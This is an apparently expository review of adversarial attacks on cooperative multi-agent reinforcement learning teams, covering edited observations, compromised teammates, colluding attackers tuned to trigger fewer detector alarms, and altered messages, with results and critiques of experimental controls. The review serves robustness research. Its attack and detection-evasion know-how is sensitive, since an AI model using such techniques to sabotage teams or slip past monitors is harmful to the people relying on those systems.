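Attacks on image classifiers are often designed to cause any wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, shifts every input number by the same small amount, up or down, whichever weakens the model's preferred output. When FGSM was used on the Stalker, the team still won 28.7% of its battles, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random. Many wrong actions, such as shooting the second-best target, do the team little harm, so the attacker has to find out which ones do a lot. QMIX's own estimate of the team's value is a poor guide to this, because its training assumes that every agent takes its best action.

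Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. They first froze the four teammates, making them part of the victim's environment, and used Q-learning to train a new policy for the victim that minimises the team's return. Some of the actions this policy selects are hard to induce because the victim scores them far below its top-scoring action. The researchers also trained a second version with a penalty in the loss, proportional to the square of this gap, so that it favours harmful actions that are easier to induce.

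The second stage changes the observation until the victim chooses the harmful action by itself. Suppose the Stalker has three legal actions and the harmful policy selects retreat for it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Attack | Stop | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the attack | 6.20 | 5.50 | 5.60 |
| Change in value per unit of enemy distance | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Change in value per unit of enemy shield | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
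| Change per unit of both together | −2.0 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Value after adding 0.2 to both features | 5.80 | 5.46 | 5.72 |
| Value after adding 0.3 to both features | 5.60 | 5.44 | 5.78 |

The method looks for a pair of features that, when increased together, raise the target action's value and lower the sum of the other actions' values. If increasing a pair has the opposite effect on both, the method can decrease the two features instead. It scores each suitable pair by multiplying the two slopes and ignoring the minus sign, here $0.6 \times 2.2 = 1.32$, and changes the highest-scoring pair. The Stalker's own health would be a bad choice because more health tends to raise the value of every action. After three steps of 0.1, retreating has the highest value, so the Stalker retreats. In practice, the slopes change with the input, so the attack recalculates them after each step. If small steps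 fail, it starts again with larger ones.

### How much the attack adds to losing a unit

Before editing any observations, Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker's actions directly to see how much harm each method of choosing actions could do. They played 500 games with each method.

| How the victim's action is chosen | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, with no attack | 20.00 | 99.80% |
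| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest value from QMIX's mixing network | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value from its own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned harmful policy with the penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

They then ran the full attack through the observations, playing 100 games per configuration. "Growing steps" are the small steps that increase after a failure.

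| Method for changing the observation | Target action | Reward lost | Average L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature pairs, growing steps | learned, with penalty | 10.62 | 8.33 |
| Feature pairs, growing steps | learned, no penalty | 10.54 | 9.01 |
| Feature pairs, steps of 0.9 | learned, with penalty | 10.43 | 9.80 |
| Feature pairs, steps of 0.9 | learned, no penalty | 10.42 | 9.62 |
| Feature pairs, steps of 0.9 | lowest value from its own network | 9.78 | 6.34 |
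| FGSM, repeated and aimed at a target | lowest value from its own network | 8.36 | 20.37 |

The best attack lowered the reward from 20 to about 9.4 and the win rate to 0%, almost exactly the same result as direct control. The paper's abstract gives the win rate before the attack as 98.9%, while its table gives 99.80%. The average L1 change was 8.33 across 96 features, or about 0.09 per feature on a scale from −1 to 1.

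The row for random actions shows that a Stalker acting at random already lowers the team's reward by 8.90 points, compared with 10.65 under the most harmful policy, and removes all but 3.4 percentage points of the team's win rate. Most of the loss therefore comes from the team having four useful units instead of five. Replays support this explanation. When the victim took the action its own network rated lowest, it walked out of the enemy's sight and was still hiding there, alive, after its team had lost. Under the learned policy, it also hid until the battle was nearly over, then approached the enemy and usually died. A reward of 9.4 means the team still dealt about 60% of the damage needed to destroy the enemy army.

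The experiment shows convincingly that someone who can edit one agent's input can take that agent out of the fight, and that the other four, trained as part of a five-agent team, don't make up for the loss. It is much weaker evidence for the researchers' hypothesis that cooperation itself creates a vulnerability. A team with only four units from the start would have been a useful control, as would random noise of the same L1 size on the victim's input. The choice of map matters too, since open-loop teams can win on 2s3z without the observations that this attack alters.

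The most harmful target was also not always the best one to aim for. With steps fixed at 0.1, the team still won 81% of its games when the attack aimed for the learned policy's actions, even with the penalty, but only 2% when it aimed for the victim's lowest-rated action. An attack can therefore drop from first to last in a ranking when its budget is reduced.

### Larger teams and a changing victim

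If losing one unit explains most of the damage, the same attack should harm a larger team less. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats Lin's attack on QMIX teams on four other StarCraft maps. It compares the attack with the paper's own method, AdapAM, which picks a new victim at every time step, and with a baseline that disturbs every agent. The table shows win rates, with the average L-infinity size of the changes in brackets.

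| Map | Agents | No attack | Lin's attack, one fixed victim | AdapAM, one victim at a time | All agents disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 32% (0.15) | 0% (0.12) | 6% (0.33) |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 25% (0.19) | 0% (0.14) | 0% (0.35) |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 43% (0.22) | 22% (0.16) | 16% (0.37) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 47% (0.23) | 28% (0.19) | 23% (0.39) |

Lin's attack does less harm to the two largest teams, as expected, and doesn't reduce the win rate to 0% on any map other than 2s3z. Still, changing what one Marine in 27 sees halves the win rate on 27m_vs_30m. The team has little margin on that map because it starts three units short, but on bane_vs_bane, where both armies have 24 units, it still loses more than half its battles. Chen and colleagues report no condition in which the victim acts at random, so their results can't separate the effect of misdirecting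 the unit from the effect of losing its contribution.

AdapAM trains a selection policy and a copy of each agent. The policy uses the state of the battle to choose a victim and a harmful action for it to take. Imitation learning produces the copies from records of what each agent observed and did. The attacker knows the copies' parameters and uses them to calculate a change to the victim's observation. It then applies that change to the real agent, so the attack never uses the team's own parameters. On average, AdapAM made smaller changes than Lin's attack and did more harm. But the victim can be a different agent at every step, so the attacker must be able to alter every agent's observations.

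The baseline that disturbs every agent comes from MARLSafe, a framework that also tests attacks on rewards and actions. Chen and colleagues describe this baseline as random noise. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes MARLSafe's original observation attack as gradient-based, so the version in this comparison may be weaker.

### c-MBA: predicting the next state

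Pham and colleagues object that training a harmful policy, as Lin's method requires, takes many games in which the attacker drives the team to failure. Their attack, c-MBA, learns to predict the environment instead. It gathers transitions (a state, the joint action and the state that followed), some from the trained team and some from agents acting at random, and fits a network $f$ to them. At each step it then searches for the change that brings the predicted next state as close as possible to a chosen failure state:

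$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(f(s, a),\ s_{fail}\big), \quad a_i = \pi_i(s_i + \delta_i), \quad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to agent $i$'s input, which is zero for non-victims, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The attacker needs the policies' parameters to trace how a change in the input alters the action and then the predicted state.

The researchers tested c-MBA mainly in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, on teams trained with MADDPG. In Ant 4x2, where each of four agents moves one leg, they set the failure state to zero horizontal speed. For a two-legged walker, they set it to zero height, which means the walker has fallen. The attack can also take its failure state from the data by picking the state that followed the lowest recorded reward. This worked as well as or better than choosing the failure state by hand. In one recorded run on Ant, attacking a single leg flipped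 the robot over at step 440.

With one victim on Ant and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, c-MBA reduced the return by 66% more than a version of Lin's attack adapted to continuous actions, 503% more than Gaussian noise and 806% more than uniform noise. If c-MBA lowered the return by 100 points, Lin's attack would lower it by about 60, Gaussian noise by 17 and uniform noise by 11. These percentages compare losses, so they don't show how much of the return the team kept. The comparison with uniform noise also somewhat favors c-MBA, because noise drawn evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 uses only half the permitted change on average.

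An accurate model was not essential. A network trained with a single pass over 200,000 transitions had a test error of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for the best network and 1.24 for an untrained one. It still attacked one leg of the Ant about as effectively as the best network did. To choose the victims, Pham and colleagues trained another network that gives each agent a weight based on the current state. On a six-agent robot, attacking the agents with the highest weights caused a drop in team return that was 33% larger than from attacking fixed agents and 80% larger than from picking new victims at random. In most of their tests, random picking did worse than staying with the best fixed victim, so changing victims helps only if the attacker chooses them well.

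The adapted version of Lin's attack was a weak comparison for c-MBA in the particle environment, where its harmful policy never learned to lower the team's reward much. In the same environment, c-MBA outperformed random noise slightly with two victim agents and by a large margin with three.

### Attacks without the policy or a copy of it

All these methods calculate their changes from the victim's network or a copy of it. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025, revised 2026) asked what an attacker can do without either. They considered one attacker who can read and change the observations but never sees an action or a reward, and another who can only add changes to the observations without seeing them.

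Their idea is to make the agents disagree. If two foragers must load the same item together and each sees it in a slightly different place, they may never meet there. The attack for the first attacker, called Misalign, trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from everybody else's. It then searches for the changes that make those predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\lVert f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\rVert_2^2, \quad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

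In this formula, $o_{-i}$ stands for the observations of all agents except $i$. The formula does not include the policies, so the attacker assumes that disagreement between observations will lead to bad joint actions.

The blind attacker uses Hadamard matrices, which contain only 1 and −1 and whose rows are all orthogonal (the products of any two rows' matching entries add up to zero). With four features and a limit of 0.1, one agent's input might change by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another's by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Each changed feature moves by the full limit, and the agents' errors are orthogonal to each other. The construction works only for certain sizes, so the attack leaves some features unchanged. On 10m_vs_11m, for example, it changes 64 of the 105 numbers in an observation.

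Andam and colleagues tested both attacks in 22 environments, mostly against teams trained with MAPPO, and averaged results over 50 episodes. As a baseline, they tried five kinds of random noise and kept whichever did the most damage at each budget. This baseline is demanding because they chose the noise after seeing the results. One kind sets every entry to exactly plus or minus the limit, so an attack can't beat the noise merely by using more of the budget. They also compared the attacks with an imitation attack, which copies the policy from 5,000 steps of observations and actions.

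| Benchmark | Tasks | Blind (Hadamard) attack against the best noise | The new attacks against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 10 | consistently more damaging | one of the two equal or better on 6 tasks |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | 6 | consistently more damaging | close on all but one task |
| StarCraft (SMAC and SMACv2) | 6 | little or no clear advantage on 3 maps | Misalign better at many budgets on 5 maps |

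On two StarCraft maps, 10m_vs_11m and zerg_5_vs_5, Misalign was almost as effective as an attack with full access to the policy. The blind attack struggled to beat noise on three maps, 10m_vs_11m, 27m_vs_30m and protoss_5_vs_5. The features it leaves unchanged can't fully explain this, because it changes 256 of the 285 features on 27m_vs_30m.

Observations from only 1,000 steps were enough for a strong Misalign attack, and collecting up to 100,000 didn't reliably improve it. In the warehouse, 1,000 steps amount to two episodes of the usual length. Andam and colleagues also used the prediction network to choose targets for the blind attack. Compared with choosing targets at random, this reduced the return further by an average of 11.5% of the undisturbed return in foraging, 6.2% in the warehouse and 6.3% on StarCraft. With two of three agents under attack in one cooperative foraging task,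 the extra loss reached 57.7%. Misalign stayed strong as long as at least half the agents were under attack.

Returns in foraging don't reflect how quickly a team collects its food, so Andam and colleagues also measured episode length. On the fully visible 8×8 foraging grid, Misalign lengthened episodes by 6% at a limit of 0.1, by 52% at 0.2 and by 286% at 0.75. In several other tasks the increase was the same at 0.5 and 0.75, probably because every episode had already reached its time limit at 0.5. On a 10×10 grid where each agent could see only one cell around itself, small limits had no dependable effect. Episodes there became 10% shorter at a limit of 0.15 and 23% longer at 0.75.

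### Why attack budgets are hard to compare

A limit of 0.05 in one paper and an average change of 8.33 in another can't be put on one scale. The table shows the size of four possible changes to a Stalker's 96 features. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 norm for its limit, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

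| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features by 0.3, as in the example above | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All 96 features by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| All 96 features by 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.82 | 8.0 |
| Four features by 2, from one end of the scale to the other | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.0 |

The last two rows have the same L1 size, close to the average in Lin's experiment. One slightly changes the whole observation, while the other replaces four readings with their opposites. The second row is the smallest change of all in the L-infinity norm, but in L1 it is eight times larger than the first. An attack that concentrates on a few features therefore looks small in L1 and large in L-infinity, while FGSM has the reverse pattern because it shifts every feature a little. FGSM needed an average L1 change of 20.37 against the Stalker, yet it did less harm than the methods that work on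 pairs.

The ranking of attacks may also change with the norm. Under an L1 limit of 1.0 on the six-agent robot, c-MBA's largest reported advantage was 156% over Lin's attack but only 37% over Gaussian noise. This suggests that noise was more effective than Lin's attack, which had clearly outperformed it under the L-infinity limit. However, Pham and colleagues reported the L-infinity figures for a different robot, Ant, so the change of robot could also explain the reversal.

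Even when two limits use the same norm, their effect depends on the units of the features. SMAC scales its features to a common range, while foraging observations in their standard form are whole numbers such as grid coordinates. A limit of 0.5 in foraging is half a cell, and rounding each number would undo any smaller change. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) clips every altered input to the range from 0 to 1, and notes that this makes the attacker weaker than the stated limit suggests. For example, lowering a feature that is already 0 has no effect. Clipping can also disrupt the blind attack's orthogonal pattern, because only some of its entries take effect.

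Attacking more agents widens the gap further. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 on all 27 Marines of 27m_vs_30m, with 285 features each, allows a total L1 change of about 770 per time step, whereas Lin's attack used 8.33 on average. Dividing by the number of agents doesn't make the two attacks equivalent. Suppose a task needs any four of five agents. The team can still succeed if a huge change disables one agent, but small changes that mislead two can make it fail.

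Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the size of the change and the number of compromised agents as separate budgets. They study teams that must keep a safety cost, such as a count of collisions, below a threshold, and prove an upper bound on how much an attack can raise it. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the change and roughly with the square of the number of compromised agents. Actual damage may not grow this way, but the bound is a reason to report the two numbers separately. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates them, testing attacks on one agent and on all agents as different conditions. Zhu and colleagues designed their attack to raise the safety cost while preserving the reward, so it would look almost harmless in a study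 that measured only returns.

The symbol $\epsilon$ usually denotes the attack budget, but in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it is the degree of control over a compromised agent, where 1 means full control. Most papers treat the budget as a limit that no change may exceed, whereas Lin's 8.33 is the average amount the attack used.

### What the attacker would need in practice

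The attacks also differ in what they demand of the attacker, both beforehand and while the team is acting.

| Attack | Agents whose input changes | Knowledge of the policies | Data and other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's | one, fixed in advance | victim's parameters | many games with control of the victim's actions and sight of the team reward |
| c-MBA | one to three in the tests | parameters | 200,000 to 1 million transitions, some from agents acting at random |
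| AdapAM | one at a time, but any of them | none | observations, actions and rewards, with control of the victims' actions while the attack is in training |
| Misalign | all, or a chosen group | none | all agents' observations, for at least 1,000 steps and then throughout the attack |
| Hadamard | all, or a chosen group | none | the number of agents and the size and range of their observations |

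Lin and colleagues justify attacking a single victim by arguing that an intruder can often get into one machine in a distributed system but not all of them. That is plausible, but the training is harder to arrange, because the owner of a working fleet would notice hundreds of failed missions and would notice c-MBA's random actions just as quickly. Both attacks realistically require a good simulator or a private copy of the team. AdapAM does not need parameters, but an attacker who can take control of any agent during preparation already has most of what they need to do harm directly.

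Misalign requires far less information but far more access. Andam and colleagues compare it to intercepting messages in transit. Under decentralised execution, however, agents don't need to send their observations anywhere, so there may be no single channel to intercept. The attacker would have to break into every agent and combine their observations in real time. The blind attack is closer to spoofing a satellite positioning signal or a laser scanner, which doesn't require reading the true measurement first. Of the five attacks, it is the most plausible for an outsider to carry out, but its advantage over noise is the least consistent.

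All five experiments edit the list of numbers that enters the network, after any processing of the raw sensor data. A real spoofed signal would change several of those numbers together. For example, SMAC gives both the distance to an enemy and its relative coordinates. The invented attack on the Stalker raised the distance but left the coordinates unchanged, which a simple consistency check could catch. Lin and colleagues repeated their attack on the continuous features alone, with similar results, but limiting the attack to those features doesn't make the altered values agree with one another.

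Full access is a reasonable assumption when a developer audits a team before releasing it, because the developer has the parameters, the simulator and as many failed games as the audit needs. As Zhu and colleagues argue, a white-box attack can then expose weaknesses that a weaker test would miss. The result estimates the worst case, though the estimate depends on how good the attack is. It doesn't measure how likely an outsider is to manage the same attack.

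## Experiments that corrupt a teammate or its messages

An attacker who controls a teammate's actions directly doesn't have to manipulate the inputs to its policy network. Each controlled agent can take any legal action, so the attack is usually limited by the number of agents controlled. The other agents' observations also stay consistent with the simulated state, unlike edited observations, because the simulator computes them from the controlled agent's real position and health.

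### One learner among fixed policies

If the teammates' policies never change, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment. Let $\alpha$ be the compromised agent and $\nu$ the rest of the team. The transition function that the attacker faces is

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\ T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$$

Here $s$ has to include the teammates' histories if their policies use memory. With a reward such as the negative of the team's return, the attacker has an ordinary single-agent problem that PPO or Q-learning can handle. The problem is stationary because no other agent is learning. The attacker doesn't need the teammates' parameters, but it needs many practice episodes with the real team or a simulated copy.

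*Adversarial Policies* (2019) used this reduction for contests between two agents, and Lin and colleagues applied it to the Stalker and its four teammates. Fixed policies are a realistic assumption for a product that customers install and leave alone. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies two competing teams, notes that months or years can pass between updates. The reduction is incomplete when several attackers each act on their own observations, because they then have to coordinate. It also doesn't show how well a team could do if it had trained with compromised teammates. Kazari and Dán (2026) propose such training in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, for attackers whose goal the team doesn't know.

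### Lost contribution and harmful influence

Suppose an attacker controls robot 1 in the pallet task. If robot 1 pushes at the first step, while robot 2 is still looking, the pallet always snaps and the team loses 12. The team would lose the same 12 if robot 1 never pushed, because robot 2 would eventually push alone. The attack therefore does no more damage than the loss of a working partner.

In most tasks both kinds of damage are possible, and a test with an idle agent can separate them:

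$$J_{normal} - J_{attack} = \underbrace{(J_{normal} - J_{idle})}_{\text{lost contribution}} + \underbrace{(J_{idle} - J_{attack})}_{\text{harm beyond that}}$$

If a team earns 20 points normally, 12 with one member idle, and 9 under attack, then 8 of the 11 points lost under attack come from losing one member's contribution. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a Stalker acting randomly did about five sixths as much damage as the attack.

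An idle agent is only one possible control, and each has weaknesses.

| Control | What stays in the task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | a body that can block others or draw enemy fire | teammates may wait for it |
| Random agent | a body that moves unpredictably | it can help or obstruct by accident |
| Removed agent | nothing | teammates may never have trained with a member missing |

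Removing an agent gives the cleanest estimate of what the team loses without it, but *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) notes that few simulators allow this during an episode. Some also lack an action that does nothing, and the paper suggests random actions as a possible substitute. SMAC lets a living unit stop, so experiments there can easily use an idle agent as a control.

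The second term in the equation still mixes physical obstruction with influence on the teammates' decisions. A compromised warehouse robot that blocks a narrow passage does harm even if the other robots' policies don't respond to it. To isolate influence, a researcher could let the attacker act but replace its entries in the teammates' observations with those of an idle agent. Any resulting drop in damage would be due to what the teammates observed. This works best where observations directly include other agents' positions or health, as in SMAC.

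Influence can also help the team. Zhu and colleagues prove that teammates compensate when a compromised agent raises the safety cost, provided that the team is already at its safety limit, the value functions are smooth, and the other agents can affect the cost. The result applies to small deviations and to teammates that respond optimally, so it doesn't guarantee that a frozen network will react this way. An attacker can also exploit compensation, as in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the attack hits one agent first and then the teammates that respond, for example by healing it or moving to guard it.

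*CuDA2* (2024) adds one to three traitors to a complete StarCraft team of six Marines fighting six enemies, or eight fighting eight. Because all the original Marines remain, the team keeps most of the contribution it would lose if a teammate were corrupted, and the traitors have to lower the win rate by interfering. The study compares its learned traitors with traitors that stop and traitors that act at random, on teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. These controls are still needed because an extra unit can help the team by drawing enemy fire. They can also behave unexpectedly, as when a random traitor wandered to the edge of the map, where the enemy couldn't find it.

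### Adversarial Minority Influence

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that explicitly rewards influence. The attacker controls one agent on a team trained with MAPPO. While preparing the attack, it can use the global state and see what the other agents do, but it never has their parameters. During the attack, it acts only on its own observation history.

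The method, AMI, first trains a network to predict each victim's next action from the state and everyone's current actions. An obvious measure of influence would be the mutual information between the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's next action $a_i'$. Leaving out the state and the other agents' actions, on which every term depends, this is

$$I(a_\alpha; a_i') = H(a_i') - H(a_i' \mid a_\alpha)$$

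where $H$ is uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that the attacker can raise this number by adapting to the victims, choosing actions that make their next moves easier to predict without changing them. They therefore drop the second term and keep only $H(a_i')$.

The remaining term, $H(a_i')$, is not a pure measure of influence. If a victim chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, $H(a_i')$ is as high as possible even though the attacker has no effect on the choice. The final version of AMI replaces high uncertainty with closeness to a chosen target action, which has a similar weakness because a victim may take that action without any influence from the attacker.

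A second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, picks the targets. It sees the global state, proposes a harmful action for each victim, and learns by trial and error which proposals lead to the highest reward for the attacker. It never acts in the environment and isn't needed after training. For discrete actions, the attacker maximises

$$r_{AMI} = r_\alpha - \lambda \sum_i \lVert p_i - \text{target}_i \rVert_1$$

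Here $r_\alpha$ is the attacker's reward from the task, and $p_i$ is victim $i$'s predicted action distribution, averaged over the attacker's possible actions. The target distribution puts all its probability on one action.

Suppose the target action for a Marine is to retreat. The prediction network gives retreat a probability of 0.1 if the attacker advances and 0.5 if it falls back. An attacker that does each half the time gets an average of 0.3, for an L1 distance of $2(1 - 0.3) = 1.4$. Always falling back reduces the distance to 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best setting on one StarCraft map, this raises the attacker's bonus from this victim by 0.04 per step. Averaging ties the bonus to the attacker's whole policy rather than to one action it happens to take.

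Li and colleagues tested AMI on six SMAC maps and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, always controlling the first agent. They compared it with three attacks from two-agent games and one from earlier work on teams. AMI did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tasks. Removing either the one-way measure or the targets weakened AMI on both tasks tested. On a six-agent running robot, restoring the dropped mutual-information term made AMI less effective than the plain attack with no influence bonus.

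On 10m_vs_11m, the nine other Marines split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, then spread their shots over several enemies instead of focusing their fire. Li and colleagues attribute both behaviours to the oracle's targets, which sent some Marines north and others straight east, and later directed them at different enemies. These behaviours are more direct evidence of the attacker's influence than its reward, which counts allied losses against enemy losses. The attacker also walked up to the enemy to get killed near the end, and if the reward counts its own unit, that death raises the reward without affecting the other Marines.

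None of these comparisons includes an idle, random or removed agent. The plain attack, which is AMI without the influence bonus, is a partial substitute. AMI's advantage over it suggests that steering the victims does extra harm, but the bonus could also help the attacker find more destructive actions of its own. The comparison also doesn't show how much damage an idle agent would have done.

### A trial on ten robots

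Li and colleagues also ran AMI on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines whose task was to gather in one place. The team and the attacker both learned in simulation and then ran on the robots with fixed parameters. In ten physical trials per method, AMI averaged 5.43 points more reward than the best alternative, and its advantage over every alternative was significant at the 5% level. The researchers believe this was the first physical test of an adversarial policy.

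The attacker's reward was the distance between the robots, so it could increase its reward by driving away. In the final positions that Li and colleagues photographed, the attacker had driven away under the attacks other than AMI, while the nine victims had gathered as usual. Under AMI, one victim joined the attacker instead of the majority.

The ten robots form 45 pairs. If the attacker leaves alone and the rest gather at a point, nine pairs are far apart. If one victim joins it, both are far from the other eight robots, which makes 16 pairs. The attacker could not have caused the seven extra pairs just by driving away, so they show that it influenced the victim. Measuring distances among only the nine victims would have captured this influence directly. Eight of the nine victims completed the task, so the trial demonstrates that one robot can lure another away, but not that it can break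 up a whole swarm.

### When several attackers share information

AMI assumes one attacker. Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, give two, three or four members of a StarCraft team to the same attacker and let them share observations. A transformer, a type of neural network that weighs its inputs against each other, combines what they see into a common summary, which each adds to its own observation. The paper tests three ways of colluding:

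- **Collective:** all the compromised agents attack at every step.
- **Disguised:** they attack together only when the expected gain passes a threshold, and otherwise follow the normal policy.
- **Spied:** each agent decides separately, and those that don't attack behave normally while passing on what they see.

The teams were trained with MAPPO on four maps that the paper labels "SMAC II", though they come from the original SMAC, not SMACv2. As baselines, Niu and colleagues extended five attacks, including AMI, to several agents that act independently. The table gives the attacker's reward, averaged over five seeds, and each row includes the best of the five baselines.

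| Map | Attackers | Best without collusion | Collective | Disguised | Spied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 2 | 16.39 | 17.31 | 17.11 | 16.96 |
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 4 | 18.24 | 19.41 | 18.93 | 18.57 |
| 8m | 2 | 13.29 | 13.68 | 13.44 | 13.38 |
| 8m | 4 | 16.86 | 17.07 | 16.79 | 16.37 |
| MMM | 2 | 15.51 | 15.66 | 15.27 | 15.16 |
| MMM | 4 | 19.14 | 19.16 | 18.91 | 18.62 |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 16.02 | 17.05 | 16.87 | 16.68 |
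| 1c3s5z | 4 | 18.59 | 18.87 | 18.47 | 17.43 |

The collective mode had the highest reward in every row, but by at most 1.17 points. Going from two attackers to four raised the collective reward by 1.8 to 3.5 points and the best independent reward by 1.9 to 3.6. The number of attackers therefore matters much more than whether they collude. On three of the four maps, the advantage of collusion shrank as the group grew, although Niu and colleagues describe an "additive adversarial synergy".

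The experiment has no test with a single attacker, so it can't show what several attackers gain over one. It also has no control in which the attackers are idle or removed. That omission matters more here than for AMI, because four attackers are half the team on 8m, and the remaining four Marines would probably lose to eight enemies even if the attackers did nothing.

The disguised and spied modes give up some damage to be harder to detect. Niu and colleagues ran a detector that flags unusual sequences of actions, and counted its alarms per time step, summed over the attackers. With three attackers on 8m, the count was 1.28 for the collective mode, 1.00 for the disguised mode and 0.96 for the spied mode, while the lowest count for any baseline was 1.45. With four attackers on MMM, however, one independent baseline did slightly more damage than the spied mode (18.80 against 18.62) and set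 off fewer alarms (1.72 against 2.07).

Niu and colleagues ran two other controls to test the timing. One made the attackers strike at random moments, as often as in the disguised mode, and the other assigned the spied mode's roles at random. Both set off about as many alarms as the original modes but did less damage. The attackers therefore benefit from choosing when to strike as well as from striking less often, but the controls don't show whether the harm at those moments comes from influence or from a unit withholding its fire.

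### Altered messages

In teams that exchange messages while acting, a message is part of the receiver's observation, so changing it is a restricted form of observation attack. Unlike a compromised teammate, the sender still behaves normally and contributes to the task. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) points out that this makes it hard to tell which messages to distrust. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) warns that the harm can spread through the team when agents pass information on.

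Papers define the attacker's budget differently. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning* caps the number of messages to each agent that the attacker can alter at every step, while *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) has the attacker alter each message with a given probability. If an agent receives five messages, a cap of two always leaves a majority unaltered. An attacker who alters each message with probability 0.2 changes one per step on average, but changes three or more in about 6% of steps.

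Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied how to choose which agent to attack, which messages to change and when. The attacker has the agents' parameters and changes some of the messages that one agent receives, each by an L2 distance of at most 1. The simplest goal is to make the victim choose any action other than its preferred one. Of the two alternatives they propose, one pushes the victim towards its lowest-rated action, and the other weights each action by how far its value falls below the best action's value. If the victim rates three actions at 6.0, 5.8 and 2.0, the gaps are 0, 0.2 and 4.0, so the worst action gets 95% of the weight.

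The attack then calculates how sensitive this goal is to each incoming message. It selects the messages with the largest gradients, the agent for which those gradients have the largest sum, and the time steps when that sum exceeds a threshold. The comparison attacks take their timing rules from single-agent research and choose messages at random.

The experiments cover 30 scenarios, which combine five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies. In the navigation task, three agents look for a landmark. In both versions of predator-prey, three hunters chase six prey. The two traffic junction tasks have up to five and up to 20 vehicles, which can only stop or go. Agents either share their full observations or use RIAL, a method in which they learn to send one of a few short codes. The table gives average team rewards when attacks hit about 75% of time steps and use the more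 damaging of the two new goals.

| Task | Shared observations: no attack | Best earlier timing rule | New attack | RIAL: no attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Predator-prey, grid moves | 42.4 | 32.7 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Predator-prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 19.8 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Small junction | −1.33 | −16.64 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.08 |
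| Large junction | −28.2 | −261.1 | −190.4 | −25.8 | −27.1 |

The new attack had the greatest impact in half of the 30 scenarios, where Standen and colleagues report that it improved on the baselines by an average of 42%. RIAL resisted most of the attacks. In the large junction, the new attack changed the victim's action in 99% of attacked steps when agents shared observations, but in at most 2% with RIAL.

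In the small junction with shared observations, attacks timed by one earlier rule always changed the victim's action but lowered the reward only from −1.33 to −1.48. The new attack succeeded in 63% of attacked steps and raised collisions from almost none to about 1.6 per episode.

In the large junction, attacks at the same frequency lowered the reward to −190.4 with the weighted goal but only to −31.2 with the simplest goal. The victim has only two actions, so both goals push it towards the same alternative, and the difference probably comes from which vehicle the attack picks and when. The simplest goal's gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the victim's preferred action, computed from its values. The weighted goal's gradient contains $p$ instead. For a driver that is 99% sure it should stop, the factors are 0.01 and 0.99. With the weighted goal, the attack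 therefore picks moments when the victim is confident, which are often the moments when a wrong move causes a crash.

Choosing the messages well mattered less. It was at least as effective as random selection in 29 of the 30 scenarios, including ties. In the large junction, random selection with the weighted goal did slightly more damage (−201.2).

Some attacks helped the team. In navigation with shared observations, attacking at a quarter of the time steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. Standen and colleagues conclude that their teams were not as well trained as the method assumes, since changing a good policy's actions shouldn't raise its reward. The action the victim rates lowest may therefore not be the worst one, and the damage was measured on mediocre teams.

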